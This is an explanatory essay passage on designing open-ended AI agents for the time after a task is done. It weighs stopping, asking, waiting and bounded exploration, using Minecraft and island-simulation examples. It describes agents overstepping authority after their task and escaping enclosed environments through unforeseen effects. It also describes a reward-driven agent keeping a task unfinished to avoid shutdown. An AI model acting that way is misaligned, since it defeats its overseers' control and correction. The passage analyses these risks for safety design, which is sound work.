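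A more detailed instruction can prevent a particular harm, but it can't cover everything an inventive agent might do. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between control and creativity. People want open-ended systems to produce things they didn't foresee, so they can't check those things in advance. Restricting an agent to what its designer has listed prevents both surprises and inventions. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, a 2025 position paper, likewise argues that systems that keep generating new things are hard to predict and to keep aligned with what people want.

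Testing an agent before release doesn't remove the risks of self-set goals. A test can show how the agent has behaved so far, but an open-ended system, as Hughes and colleagues define it, keeps surprising its observer, so the agent may later set goals of a kind the test didn't include.

Clear cases of an agent overstepping its authority after finishing its task are hard to establish, because the record has to show that the task was finished. The island agent that went on from two towers to five doesn't qualify, because its task was still unfinished.

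Cloos and colleagues, who ran the island simulation, accept that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They propose that agents, like children, should play where the setting allows it and follow instructions strictly elsewhere, such as when controlling a car on the road or a robot in a factory. They also want more monitoring during play, because agents have the most freedom then. In their own simulation, they recorded every run in full and cut each agent off from the internet, the simulator's code and the other agents.

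An enclosed environment protects people only if the agent can't get out, and its builders may not know everything it allows. The mid-jump throw that surprised the island's designers was harmless, but in another environment an equally unexpected effect could let the agent escape. An agent's notes can also carry a goal from the enclosed environment to the next place it works, unless someone clears or checks them in between.

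### What to specify for the time after completion

When an agent finishes its task, its designer can have it stop, ask what to do next, wait, or explore within limits. The designer has to include the chosen rule in training or testing, so some practice episodes must continue after the task is done.

Stopping is the easiest rule to enforce, because the program around the agent can end the run. But the agent loses whatever it might have discovered by continuing, and if the run ends because the task was wrongly judged complete, the mistake can't be corrected. If the island agent had stopped at two towers, it would never have learned that the rock makes blocks. Stopping can also bring back the conflict between killing the dragon and earning the exploration reward. If an agent is rewarded for exploring and has learned that the dragon's death ends the run, it has a reason to leave the dragon alive.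 *Goal Hijacking* makes the same point about an agent that earns a bonus for every step it stays active but must shut down to complete its task. The rule is therefore safest for agents that get no reward for continuing.

An agent that asks a person before taking on a new goal leaves the choice with that person but takes up their time. If it finishes 40 tasks a day and needs two minutes of attention after each one, the person spends 80 minutes a day responding. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The agent also needs a way to ask, which Kozachek and Srivastava's agents lacked, and a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

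An agent that waits remains available for the next task and leaves the world as it is. But waiting can be expensive for a language-model agent if a program keeps prompting it and it has to reply each time. Cloos and colleagues estimate that all their runs together cost about $8,000, some of which was spent on replies that contained only a full stop. A better design would wake the agent only when something happens. Waiting can also allow harm. If the fight with the dragon has started a fire, an agent that does nothing lets it spread.

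Exploring within limits takes the most work to specify. One possible rule allows an unsupervised agent only to inspect its surroundings, report what it finds, make tools, and do maintenance that it can undo. The table applies this rule to the shared Minecraft world.

| Allowed activity | Example after the dragon | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Check the portal and the walls for damage | The agent may open a neighbour's chests, and walking into new areas makes the game create terrain |
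| Reporting | Leave a note about a gap in the wall | Too many notes, and nobody reads the important one |
| Making tools | Write a program that sorts the storehouse | The program may do damage when someone runs it later |
| Reversible maintenance | Put stray items back in their chests | The agent can undo this only if it recorded where the items were |

Under this rule, the agent can't build its cathedral, but it can report that it would like to. The rule prevents the kind of activity that made the island agents interesting to watch, but it also means the owner can usually fix any problems the next morning.

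The rule depends heavily on what "undo" means. An agent can put back a block of stone, but it can't bring back a neighbour's tame wolf or make someone forget a message. A change may also become irreversible over time as other players build on what the agent has moved. A designer can make the limits firmer by enforcing them in software, for example by giving the agent no way to break other players' blocks. Limits that exist only in the prompt hold only as long as the agent understands and follows them.

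Small risks also add up when nobody is watching the agent. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage that can't be repaired, 100 steps carry a risk of about 1%, and 1,000 steps carry a risk of about 9.5%. Limiting the number of steps between reports reduces that risk, but it also prevents the agent from taking on any project that needs more steps.

The designer can relax the limits considerably by giving the agent a copy of the world to work in. The agent can build its cathedral there, even if that involves the neighbour's wall, and the owner can then decide whether to allow it in the original. Running the copy takes extra computing power, and the copy doesn't include the neighbours, so the agent won't find out how they feel about the wall.
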